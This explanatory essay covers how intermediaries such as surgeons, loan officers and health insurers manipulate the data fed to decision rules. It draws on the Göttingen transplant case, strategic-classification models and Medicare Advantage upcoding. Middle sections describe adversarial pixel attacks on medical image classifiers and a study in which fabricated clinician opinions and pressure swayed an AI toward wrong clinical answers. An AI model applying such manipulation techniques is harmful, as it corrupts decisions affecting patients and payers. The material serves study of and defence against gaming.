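# Strategic manipulation of AI inputs by human intermediaries

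## Who supplies an AI system's inputs and what they stand to gain

Many automated systems make decisions about one person using data that someone else supplies. For example, a loan officer enters an applicant's debts, or an insurer sends the government its members' diagnoses. Those who supply the data often have a stake in the result, and some slant the data to influence it. Researchers study this behaviour mostly under the name of strategic classification, which deals with prediction rules when parties who know the rule can spend money or effort to change its inputs.

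*Versuchter Totschlag und/oder versuchte Körperverletzung* (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), describes how a transplant surgeon in Göttingen arranged for false reports about six of his patients to go to Eurotransplant in 2010 and 2011. Eurotransplant is a foundation in the Netherlands that allocates donor organs across eight European countries. For each donor liver, it ranks emergencies and patients who need several organs first, then orders the other candidates by MELD score, which combines three blood values to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months. The risk is 1 per cent at a score of 6 and 98 per cent at the top score of 40. One of the three values is creatinine, a marker of kidney function. If a patient has had dialysis twice in the week before the creatinine test, the rule replaces the measured value with the maximum, 4.0 milligrams per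 decilitre. The surgeon's centre reported two dialysis sessions for each of the six patients, although none had taken place, so all six entered the ranking with a higher score than they were due.

The MELD score is plain arithmetic with no machine learning, but the same episode could have happened with a machine-learning system. The patient is the subject, the person the data describe. The surgeon is the intermediary, who supplies data about the subject to a system that decides about the subject. The decision maker sets the rule and acts on its output. In Germany two bodies shared that role, since the German Medical Association issued the guidelines and Eurotransplant applied them. Eurotransplant had to follow the ranking strictly, even if it knew that someone further down needed the liver more. Such a rigid rule makes a false input valuable because the decision maker doesn't reassess the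 patient's condition.

Most of the theory involves only two parties. In the standard model, described in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a decision maker announces a rule and the people subject to it change their own features. For example, a would-be borrower opens extra credit accounts, or a student retakes an admissions test. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which the government pays private insurers to cover patients. In its model, the manipulating party is an organisation that alters the reported features of the people it serves. The equations are much the same when an insurer replaces the borrower, but the behaviour can be quite different.

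An intermediary sees many more cases than the person being assessed. A borrower may meet a bank's scoring rule a few times in a lifetime, while the loan officer uses it every working day and can notice which entries change the result. Podimata remarks that people who adapt to a rule seldom have full information about it. That is less true of American health insurers, who can read the payment model because the government publishes it, as Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's Gaming the System?* Volume also makes investment worthwhile. Hardly any patient would hire a firm to search their own medical chart for extra diagnoses, but insurers pay contractors to do that, according to Kaur and colleagues. The money may also go to the intermediary alone. Upcoding, which means recording more diagnoses or services, or more serious ones, than the facts support, brings the insurer a higher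 payment and the patient no clear benefit.

An intermediary who games a system may be serving their own interests or someone else's. The Göttingen surgeon acted for his patients. The trial court found no sign that anyone had paid him improperly, and did not find that he mainly wanted to raise his transplant count. The risk fell on the patients whom his own patients overtook. He knew that one of them might die waiting, but trusted that another liver would arrive in time.

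Prosecutors in Texas allege the reverse, that a liver surgeon entered false information that made his own patients ineligible for donor organs, without the knowledge of the patients or others treating them (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*). *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*, in The Independent, reports that the indictment covers five patients between March 2023 and March 2024, one of whom could receive no offers for about 149 days and died under the surgeon's care. Prosecutors have given no motive. The surgeon, who is presumed innocent unless convicted, was due back in federal court in August 2026 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*).

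Some intermediaries have no stake in the subject's outcome. A clinician who types an invented reason to clear an alert may only want to get on with the work. This matters for designing defences because a payer can reasonably guess that insurers lean towards reporting more diagnoses, but the body that runs a waiting list cannot so easily guess which way a false entry will skew the results.

### Four ways to move an input

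Misreporting means entering a value that differs from the true one, as with the invented dialysis. Doing so knowingly and for money is generally fraud. The Houston surgeon faces five counts of making false statements in health care matters, each of which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. German prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter because no other offence fit better. The trial court acquitted him in 2015, and the BGH let the acquittal stand, finding no serious legal error in the conclusion that he had not intended to kill or injure anyone. In 2013, parliament had created a specific offence for doctors who deliberately record or transmit a false state of health to favour a patient on the list, punishable by up to two years in prison. He was probably not the only one. Inspectors examined all 24 German liver programmes for 2010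 and 2011 and found signs of systematic, deliberate misstatement at four of them, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. Even where misreporting is illegal, the law may not deter it. Chang and colleagues say that upcoding is illegal but rarely penalised.

An intermediary can also manipulate a system using only true statements, by seeking out favourable facts and leaving out the rest. American transplant centres must renew each liver patient's MELD score on a schedule, every seven days for the sickest group and every month, three months or year for the others. They may also submit a new score at any time in between. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) draws on records that Gordon and colleagues analysed in 2021, in which centres reported a rise in a patient's score promptly but held back a fall until the end of the permitted window.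 Every laboratory value could be correct, and the schedule allows this timing, but some livers still go to patients who have since improved.

A decision maker cannot tell whether missing information was withheld or never existed. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) gives the example of an applicant who takes two tests and reports only the better score. This applicant's record looks the same as that of someone who took only one test. If all applicants had complete records, the decision maker could reject anyone who left something out, and applicants would have to disclose everything. Because some applicants really do have incomplete records, others can withhold information without being detected.

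The third form is repeated entry. A loan officer enters an applicant's figures, sees that the score is too low, changes a figure and tries again until the score clears the cut-off. This is misreporting if the last figure is false, but a second entry may well correct the first, for example when the applicant forgot a savings account. The disputed cases are those in which several figures are defensible, such as income with and without irregular overtime pay. The problem then is that the officer stops once the score passes. An officer who rechecks every refusal but no approvals will correct the mistakes that hurt applicants and keep the ones that help them, even if each correction is honest.

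Genuine modification changes the true value, so the report stays accurate. A doctor who treats a patient's high blood pressure and then records a lower reading has done this lawfully, and most decision makers would welcome it. But a true report can still mislead. Podimata separates features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. A student who studies more becomes a better candidate, whereas a borrower who opens more credit accounts has truthfully changed the record but is no more likely to repay. If the Göttingen patients had really undergone two dialysis sessions they did not need, every report to Eurotransplant would have been accurate, but the ranking would have been just as wrong. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez credit Snyder (2010) with the first evidence in economics that treatments in liver transplantation were themselves subject to gaming. Laws against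 false statements do not cover unnecessary treatment that is accurately reported, so objections to it have to rest on medical ethics or on rules against billing for unnecessary care.

### Data error and adversarial examples

Medical and financial records contain many unintended mistakes. The BGH noted that the MELD score is not consistently reliable even when everyone is honest, because laboratories' measurements differ and the score puts patients with little muscle mass at a disadvantage. Such errors can be large and, as with muscle mass, systematic, but they do not depend on what the score is used for. If Eurotransplant dropped the dialysis clause, laboratories would disagree as much as before, but inventing a dialysis session would no longer move a patient up the waiting list.

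Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart expressed in a 1975 article on monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A diagnosis code that predicts a patient's costs well in old records may predict them worse once an insurer's income depends on it.

Averaging over many patients cancels random errors but does not remove a bias that all intermediaries share. Looking for unusual entries does not help much either. Fraud detection often works by flagging outliers, but Chang and colleagues point out that gamed inputs may not be outliers if gaming is common or each change is small.

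Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has crafted, usually by computation, to make a model err. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) built three image classifiers modelled on the best medical systems of the time, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. Their attacks succeeded on all three, both with and without access to the model's inner workings. In one test, a classifier rated a photograph of a harmless mole as benign with more than 99 per cent confidence. The researchers then altered each pixel by a tiny amount, in a pattern optimised to disrupt the model, and the classifier rated the result malignant with 100 per cent confidence. The two pictures look identical to the human eye. Adversarial examples also differ from data errors in that such a pattern has practically no chance of arising by accident.

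The model in that experiment was at fault because it had learned to respond to something medically meaningless. The rule applied to the Göttingen reports had no such fault. Dialysis is supposed to raise a patient's priority, and the rule used the information it received as its designers intended. Making a classifier robust to altered pixels would not protect it any better against a false statement of fact. Kaur and colleagues make a similar distinction between attacks that reach the data from outside and manipulation that the deployed rule itself induces.

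The 2018 paper suggested that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on a reimbursement algorithm, since it often involves finding subtle combinations of codes that change the payment. This stretches the term, but the two practices do overlap. Software that searched thousands of code combinations for the highest-paying one, with each code truthful by itself, would be hard to classify as one or the other.

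### The 2019 warning

The same group brought the argument to a wider audience in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*. The article uses billing to show who might have a reason to attack a medical AI system. American insurers process billions of claims a year. Providers want the highest payment and insurers the lowest, and insurers were increasingly using machine learning to screen claims. In an interview for Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson suggested that trouble is more likely to come from anyone whose goal in submitting data differs from that of the system's owner than from a malicious doctor who tampers with cancer diagnoses.

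Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters and insurers to respond to each other in escalating steps. If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when a classifier flags the photograph as melanoma, fraudsters might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer starts checking that the picture belongs to the patient, they might make invisible changes to the right picture. Finlayson and colleagues also saw a grey area between honesty and fraud. Rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. They also found that the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for components of metabolic syndrome, such as hypertension, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tended to refuse the combination of obesity and metabolic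 syndrome. A doctor who follows this advice leaves out a true code without entering a false one, arguably for the patient's sake as well as the practice's.

In one difficult hypothetical case, a physician is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but knows that the insurer's risk model will reject it. She must decide whether to enter the phrases that guarantee approval. Finlayson told Metz and Smith (2019) that even a well-meant entry can do harm later, because altered data may stay on the patient's permanent record and affect other decisions.

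The article's evidence on motive was much stronger than its evidence on method. Upcoding was already widespread, but the authors acknowledged that no one had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. They suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image or record at capture so that investigators could detect later tampering, such as a scan altered on its way to the insurer. This would not detect the manipulation in the Göttingen reports, because the false value was there from the moment of entry.

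Newer systems also read free text, which an intermediary may be able to manipulate without any computation. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a plausible opinion from a clinician, fabricated to support a wrong answer, could move an AI system away from a correct decision. Claimed authority, institutional affiliation and repeated pressure also affected the system's decisions.

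## A model of how an intermediary decides what to report

How far an intermediary shades an entry depends on what they would gain from the change and what they would have to give up to make it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into the model that most later work builds on. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates with success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy books and leave them unread in the attic, and the number stops predicting much about how their children will do.

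The model is a game between two players. A "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. A "Contestant", who knows the rule, can then alter the features of a case at a cost. If f(y) is the verdict on a report y, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing the true features x to y, the Contestant submits the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), which economists call the best response. The Jury does well when its verdict on the report matches the correct verdict on the true features. Its rule is therefore judged by the post-manipulation error, the error that remains after the Contestant responds, and a rule that fitted last year's data perfectly can still do badly.

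The Contestant is a family in the school example and an insurer in the insurance model of Kaur and colleagues, which replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a prediction that rises steadily with the report. In the simplest case, with a single input, a government pays insurers θx plus a constant for each patient, where x is a severity score and the weight θ is the payment for one more point. An insurer can overstate the score by a points at a manipulation cost of ½Ha². H measures how hard the input is to move, including the wages of people who search charts, the trouble of producing evidence and the risk of punishment. Because a is squared, each extra point of overstatement costs more than the last, which is plausible if insurers use the easiest opportunities first.

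The insurer chooses the overstatement a that maximizes θa − ½Ha². A little more overstatement brings in θ per point and costs Ha per point, so the insurer stops where the two are equal, at a = θ/H. This raises the payment by θa, or θ²/H. The best choice of a doesn't depend on the true score x, so the insurer overstates every patient's score by the same amount.

If θ = 2 and H = 4, with money in thousands of dollars, the insurer overstates each score by half a point, which raises the payment by $1,000. The manipulation costs $500, and the insurer keeps the other $500. If the government halves the weight θ to 1, the overstatement falls to a quarter of a point and raises the payment by $250. This increase is a quarter of the original because the insurer overstates the score by half as much and each point of overstatement adds half as much to the payment.

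Halving the weight means the formula pays only half of what real differences in severity warrant. A payer that knows θ and H can do better by keeping the original weight and subtracting $1,000 from every payment. Kaur and colleagues show that no other rule has a lower error after manipulation, provided the payer knows the costs exactly. But the insurer still spends $500 per patient on pushing up scores, and an insurer that reported honestly would receive $1,000 too little for each patient.

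### Even and uneven inflation

Suppose a second, bolder insurer has H = 2, perhaps because it has better software or fears auditors less. It overstates each score by one point, and its payments rise by 2, while the cautious insurer's still rise by 1. If the government subtracts the average increase, 1.5, from both insurers' payments, it underpays the cautious insurer by $500 per patient and overpays the bolder one by the same amount.

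The government could subtract 1 from one insurer's reports and 2 from the other's if it knew their costs, but it sees only the reports. Suppose the formula gives $12,000 for a patient before any deduction. The right payment is $11,000 if the cautious insurer covers the patient and $10,000 if the bold one does. Comparing the insurers' average scores does not show which one inflates more, because the insurer with the higher average may have sicker patients. A payer can subtract inflation that is the same across insurers, but uneven inflation destroys information because the same report can stand for patients in different states of health.

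Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give a general account of this loss. People in their model differ in their "natural action", which is the value they would show if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can raise that value. An observer who sees only the final value cannot separate the two. As the stakes rise, the final value reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the insurance example, the true severity score is the natural action, and 1/H measures gaming ability.

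*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) works out how a decision maker should respond to manipulation. It models the report as η + mβγ, where η is the natural action, m is how easy the input is to manipulate in general, β is the weight the decision rule puts on the report, and γ is gaming ability. The decision maker wants an output as close as possible to η. If everyone has the same γ, the report still fully reveals η at any weight, so all the loss in the model comes from differences in γ.

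In one of their examples, m is 1, and η and γ vary equally across people and are unrelated. A naive decision maker who fits the rule to unmanipulated data chooses a weight of 1. By their formula, the expected squared error after people respond is as large as if the decision maker had ignored the data and given everyone the average, even with the constant term adjusted. A decision maker who keeps refitting the rule to new data may eventually settle at a weight of about 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. This removes about two thirds of the error. The best weight, about 0.59, removes about 71 per cent.

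At a weight of 0.68, the rule already makes the best use of the data it receives, so a slightly smaller weight barely worsens the fit. The smaller weight is better overall because it reduces manipulation and makes the data more informative. The gain over refitting is modest in this example, but it can be very large when the people with the lowest true values game the most. In an extreme case of this kind, refitting produces a rule hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best weight gives nearly perfect results.

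But the decision maker must be able to keep the weight at 0.59, even though re-estimating it from the data would then give 0.74. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underused credit data in this way would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. A government that pays all the insurers in a programme has no such competitors, so it can probably keep to a low weight more easily. Kaur and colleagues also reduce weights, using a standard technique called ridge regression and removing some inputs.

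In their slides on *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik include manipulation skill, private gain and "willingness to cheat" in gaming ability. Differences in motive therefore make reports less informative, just as differences in how hard manipulation is do. Fischer and Verrecchia reached a similar conclusion about company accounts in 2000. In their model, as summarised by Nguyen (2015) in *Reporting Bias*, investors who do not know what a manager is trying to achieve cannot fully correct for the bias in the manager's report. For example, if half of the surgeons who report to a waiting list push scores up by 1 and half push them down by 1, average inflation is zero, so subtracting it leaves the ranking wrong.

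Muddling seems to do no harm when the ability to raise a score also helps with whatever the score is supposed to predict. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for leading universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared for the test, but the high-stakes scores were better at predicting how students did at college. Frankel and Kartik allow for such cases, and find that a decision maker who cares enough about gaming ability should raise the weight above the refitted value. This exception is less likely to help a health payer, because an insurer's skill at finding codes reveals little about how ill a patient is.

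### Cut-offs

Many systems make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, so a case that just passes gets the same result as one that passes easily. Suppose a passing prediction is worth B to the intermediary and a failing one is worth nothing. To raise a prediction by d points, the intermediary has to move the input by d/θ, at a cost of ½H(d/θ)². This is worthwhile if the cost is less than B, that is, if d is less than θ√(2B/H).

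With θ = 2 and H = 4 as before, and B = 2, the limit is 2 points. (Hardt and colleagues also value passing at 2, because they score a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as +1.) A case that is 1.9 points short costs about 1.8 to lift, so the intermediary lifts it. A case that is 2.1 points short would cost about 2.2, so the intermediary reports it truthfully. If passing became four times as valuable, the limit would double to 4 points.

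Under the graded payment, the cautious insurer raised every patient's prediction by 1, which kept the patients in the right order. With a cut-off, it leaves most predictions alone because they already pass or are too far below to be worth the cost of raising. It raises the rest only to the cut-off, since going further would cost money and earn nothing. A patient who was 0.1 points short and one who was 1.9 points short now look identical, so a cut-off destroys information even when all intermediaries have the same costs. Frankel and Kartik point out that an upper limit on the input can have the same effect, because people pile up at the top of the scale.

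The decision maker can still recover the right verdicts by moving the line. If it demands 2 points more than it really wants, intermediaries can lift only those cases that truly exceeded the old line. Hardt and colleagues prove that a corrected threshold is all the Jury needs for a family of "separable" costs, in which each possible report has a price and the Contestant pays the difference between two prices. The books are an example, because going from 50 to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. The Jury can find a threshold close to the best one from a reasonable number of labelled examples. (The squared cost used here is not separable, but with a single score a higher line works in the same way.)

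Hardt and colleagues show that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than its close neighbours, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are in fact the same.

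A higher line also changes who has to manipulate. A patient who truly scores 1 point above the old line now fails unless someone inflates the score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" as the expected cost to a qualified person of getting the right verdict. For a broad class of costs, any increase in the institution's accuracy also increases this burden, and the institution's best rule maximizes it. That work concerns people who supply their own data. When an intermediary supplies the data, the burden may fall on someone who cannot do anything about it, such as a qualified patient whose doctor refuses to exaggerate.

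Differences between intermediaries also make it hard to choose how far to raise the line. The bold intermediary (H = 2) can lift cases from up to 2.8 points below the line. If the decision maker raises the line by 2 points, the bold intermediary still gets some unqualified cases through. If the decision maker raises it by 2.8, the cautious intermediary can no longer lift every case that deserves to pass.

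### What the model leaves out

The payer in these examples knows H. Chang and colleagues observe that, in practice, it is unclear how to quantify the cost of fraud because upcoding is rarely penalized, and that for-profit and non-profit insurers may have different incentives. Their model gives each insurer a separate "gaming deterrence parameter" that scales its costs. Kaur and colleagues calculate how large an error a wrong guess can cause. In their example, θ is 1 and the payer knows only that 1/H is between 0.5 and 2.5. It subtracts the midpoint, 1.5, and can still be wrong by up to 1 in either direction.

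A rough estimate of costs may still be better than none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they assumed was only approximately right. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Researchers can also measure costs directly. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) paid people in Kenya to change how they used their phones and recorded how much they responded. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, as one would expect. Researchers could not run quite the same experiment on insurers, because it would mean paying insurers to misreport.

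Hardt and colleagues also assume that the Contestant knows the rule, as American health insurers do. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Camacho and Conover on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could join a public programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) gives a condition under which a rule designed to withstand gaming makes more errors when it is hidden from people than when they know it.

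The game also lasts only one round, whereas payers and intermediaries deal with each other for years. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a decision maker who judges one case after another and sees only the altered features, followed by the true outcome. The decision maker cannot tell what the same people would have reported under another rule. The paper's algorithms get around this by accepting everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds, so that nobody has a reason to manipulate and the true features appear. A bank using this method would have to approve some loans that it expects to lose money on. If the decision maker also has a complete list of the changes people can make, it can learn about as fast as if nobody were gaming. Without the list, learning can be far slower, and the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to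 the number of rules under consideration.

The model represents professional norms poorly. When the cost is ½Ha², the first tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing, so every intermediary with something to gain will exaggerate at least slightly. Many doctors and loan officers presumably don't. Adding a fixed cost for making any false entry would probably be more realistic. At θ = 2, the cautious insurer makes a profit of $500 per patient from manipulation and the bold one makes $1,000, so a fixed cost of $600 would keep only the cautious insurer honest. At half the weight, the profits fall to $125 and $250, and both would report truthfully. Norms may therefore make a low weight more effective than the basic formula implies. They also make inflation more uneven, because only some intermediaries report truthfully, and a common deduction then takes money from the honest ones.

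The formula assumes that the intermediary receives the whole gain. In reality it may share the gain with the subject, or care about the subject's share as well as its own. If it responds to only a fraction s of the gain, the best shift becomes sθ/H and the prediction rises by sθ²/H. An intermediary with no stake in the outcome would then never misreport, which is wrong for the clinician who invents a reason to clear an alert. The formula penalises departures from the truth, but for a busy clinician the true answer may take more effort. Frankel and Kartik build on 1996 work on divided loyalties by Prendergast and Topel, in which an intermediary's favouritism leaves a firm with worse information about how well a worker suits the job.

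Finally, Hardt and colleagues treat the right verdict as fixed, so they count every change to the input as a distortion. That assumption fails when the change reflects a real improvement. Suppose a system predicts patients' health from a measure of how well their blood pressure is controlled, and pays clinics more for better predicted health. If a clinic improves a patient's measure by half a point through treatment, and the patient's health improves by as much as the formula predicts, the higher payment is correct. If health improves by only half that amount, half of the rise is inflation. Frankel and Kartik observe that a decision maker who values the higher input for its own sake should put more weight on it than accuracy alone would justify, which can reverse their advice to keep the weight low.

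## Diagnosis codes and payments to health insurers

The American government expects to pay Medicare Advantage insurers about $615 billion in 2026, divided partly according to diagnoses that the insurers themselves submit. About 35 million people belonged to the programme in 2025, 55 per cent of those eligible. The rest stayed in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. A Medicare Advantage insurer instead receives a fixed sum per member, regardless of how much care the member needs. If that sum were the same for everyone, insurers would have a strong incentive to attract healthy people and avoid sick ones. Risk adjustment reduces this incentive by paying more for people whose recorded diagnoses predict higher spending. These figures come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission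 (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

### From diagnosis to payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, derives its payment formula from data on patients in traditional Medicare. It fits an ordinary linear regression that predicts their spending in one year from their diagnoses in the year before. The inputs are yes-or-no facts (Enache and Rose, 2026, *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*). Some are demographic, such as age band and sex. Another 115 are hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), which group diagnoses that cost similar amounts to treat. Each input has a published weight, and a patient's risk score is the sum of the weights that apply. The average patient in traditional Medicare has a score of 1.0.

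Some illnesses have several HCCs for different degrees of severity. Chronic kidney disease has four, and if a patient's record contains more than one of them, only the most severe counts. An insurer can therefore raise a patient's score either by adding a new condition or by moving the patient to a more severe category of a condition already recorded.

A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face appointment, and the patient's medical record supports it. Each year's diagnoses affect only the following year's payment, so an insurer keeps being paid for a chronic illness only if someone records it again every year.

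A 67-year-old woman who lives at home, qualifies for Medicare by age and does not receive Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) has a demographic weight of 0.330. A diabetes diagnosis adds 0.166. CMS then makes two corrections to the score, set out for 2027 in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). It divides the score by 1.079, because average scores in traditional Medicare have risen since the formula's reference year, and takes off 5.9 per cent to allow for heavier coding by insurers. CMS multiplies the result by a base rate, which depends on the insurer's bid and a local ceiling. If the base rate is $1,000 a month, the payment is as follows.

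| Step | No diabetes code | Diabetes code |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.330 | 0.496 |
| Divided by 1.079 | 0.306 | 0.460 |
| Reduced by 5.9 per cent | 0.288 | 0.433 |
| Monthly payment | $288 | $433 |

One code raises the payment by half, or about $1,740 a year. Other conditions add more. MedPAC calculates that, under the weights in force in 2022, insurers received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes and $11,630 if he was also diagnosed with vascular disease.

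In traditional Medicare, most doctors bill by procedure and gain little from listing every diagnosis. CMS therefore estimates its weights on data with relatively little manipulation, then applies them to payments to insurers, which have a strong incentive to manipulate diagnosis codes. This is close to the naive rule in Frankel and Kartik's model.

### How codes reach the record

Insurers and clinicians are both intermediaries here. The insurer submits the codes and receives the payment, but a clinician must have seen the patient. Insurers therefore put much of their effort into finding diagnoses that clinicians made but did not report, or into getting clinicians to make more.

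An insurer usually starts by looking for members who probably have an unrecorded condition. It can find them through old claims and prescriptions, since someone who takes insulin very likely has diabetes. The insurer can then pay nurses or medical assistants to read the patient's chart for diagnoses that the doctor left off the bill. In records from 2022, MedPAC found 9.0 million HCCs supported only by a chart review, and not by any record of a hospital or physician encounter that year. These HCCs brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023, or 6 per cent of all payments. Some insurers and their contractors appear to use artificial intelligence to choose the charts most likely to yield revenue.

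A review that looks only for missing diagnoses will not remove unsupported ones, even if every code it adds is accurate. Several lawsuits allege that insurers conducted such one-sided reviews.

A second source is the health risk assessment, a questionnaire and check-up that covers a patient's conditions and habits. Here a clinician enters the diagnosis, sometimes based on what the patient reports, so an old or mistaken diagnosis can be recorded. MedPAC found 5.7 million HCCs in 2022 that appeared only in these assessments and were worth $15 billion in payments the following year. About 80 per cent of that money came from assessments at annual wellness visits or a new member's first preventive examination. The rest, roughly $3 billion, came from assessments in members' homes. Insurers often send clinicians to carry out these home visits, which have attracted much of the criticism.

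Some insurers also send the patient's own doctor a form listing suspected diagnoses and ask the doctor to confirm them and put them on later claims. They may pay for each completed form or each code. The doctor can refuse to confirm a diagnosis, but the form draws attention to conditions that raise the insurer's payment, and the doctor has more to gain from agreeing.

A doctor has a greater stake in diagnosis codes when the insurer owns the medical group or pays it a percentage of the insurer's Medicare revenue. One insurer reportedly offers its physician groups bonuses and uses a dashboard to compare how many chronic conditions they have identified. In a 2025 working paper that MedPAC summarises, Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice of this kind. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 per cent within two years and by 35 per cent within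 five. Their use of care did not rise to match, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. Such a large change is hard to explain by worsening health, though better recording of old illnesses could account for part of it.

MedPAC attributes about half of the extra coding in 2023 to chart reviews and health risk assessments. The other half came from payments to doctors, shared revenue and other methods that are harder to trace in the data. A payer that banned chart reviews and assessments as sources of diagnoses would leave much of the incentive in place, and insurers could shift their spending to doctors.

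### Measuring the cost

MedPAC projects that higher coding intensity will add $22 billion to Medicare's payments in 2026. This is part of the $76 billion more that Medicare will pay for Medicare Advantage members than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes most of that, $57 billion, to favourable selection, which means that people who join Medicare Advantage tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before an insurer does anything.

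The coding estimate starts from the average risk scores in the two programmes. MedPAC works out how far apart the scores should be given members' age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution, and counts any remaining difference as coding. Enache and Rose write the method as one ratio divided by another. Suppose Medicare Advantage members score 12 per cent higher on average, and demographic differences alone would make them score 2 per cent higher. Dividing 1.12 by 1.02 gives about 1.098, so coding intensity is just under 10 per cent.

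MedPAC projects about that level for 2026. The 5.9 per cent deduction offsets more than half of it. Scores are still about 4 per cent too high, which yields the $22 billion.

The figure is projected from data that end in 2024, and last year's projection was much too high. In 2025 the commission expected coding to cost $40 billion that year, the number Kaur and colleagues quote. It now estimates $28 billion for 2025, because scores under the revised payment formula were lower than it had assumed and coding had grown more slowly since the pandemic. The new projection does not explicitly allow for insurers learning which codes raise payments under the revised formula. They seem to have done so before, since coding intensity grew faster while CMS was phasing in an earlier revision in 2014 and 2015.

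The method also assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and residence are equally sick in both programmes. If Medicare Advantage members were sicker, MedPAC would mistake the difference for an effect of coding. MedPAC has tested this assumption by adding other characteristics, which changed the result little.

Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton dealt with this problem differently in *Upcoding* (2020), by studying whole counties with data from 2006 to 2011. A county's population does not become sicker when more of its residents join Medicare Advantage. If Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare recorded illness in the same way, moving people between them would leave the county's average risk score unchanged, even if only the healthiest residents moved. Geruso and Layton found that the average rose with the share of residents in Medicare Advantage, which suggests that the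 same person gets a higher score there.

According to MedPAC's summary of Geruso and Layton's results, the risk scores of people who joined Medicare Advantage rose about 6 per cent faster than scores in traditional Medicare in the first year and about 2 per cent faster in the second. Geruso and Layton also found a difference of about 16 per cent for plans owned by health care providers, which is consistent with insurers getting more codes when doctors share their interests. Their estimates could be misleading if Medicare Advantage grew fastest in counties where health was getting worse for other reasons. But their method does not require members of the two programmes to be alike, so it is reassuring that the results are in the same direction as those from MedPAC's method.

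Newer studies using other methods have produced slightly larger estimates than MedPAC's. Jacobs and Layton (2025), for instance, tracked people who switched from traditional Medicare and put coding intensity at 18.6 per cent in 2021. These estimates all predate the formula's revision, so they support MedPAC's account of the past more than its projection for 2026.

### The insurers' reply

Insurers argue that much of the difference is real illness that traditional Medicare fails to record, and they also dispute the size of the difference. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. If that figure describes scores before the 5.9 per cent deduction, CMS already deducts too much. If it describes scores after the deduction, it is comparable to MedPAC's figure of 4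 per cent, and the disagreement is much smaller.

The claim about unrecorded illness is partly right, and MedPAC accepts it. A doctor who bills by procedure has little reason to list a stable condition that did not affect the visit. Enache and Rose point out that comparisons between the programmes will exaggerate upcoding unless they allow for this. Coding intensity includes accurate diagnoses as well as false ones, so the $22 billion is not an estimate of fraud. Some critics blur the distinction, including the USC Schaeffer Center, which defends MedPAC's findings and uses "upcoding" for any diagnoses beyond the norms of traditional Medicare. Only an unknown part of the difference is upcoding in the narrower sense of recording more than the facts support.

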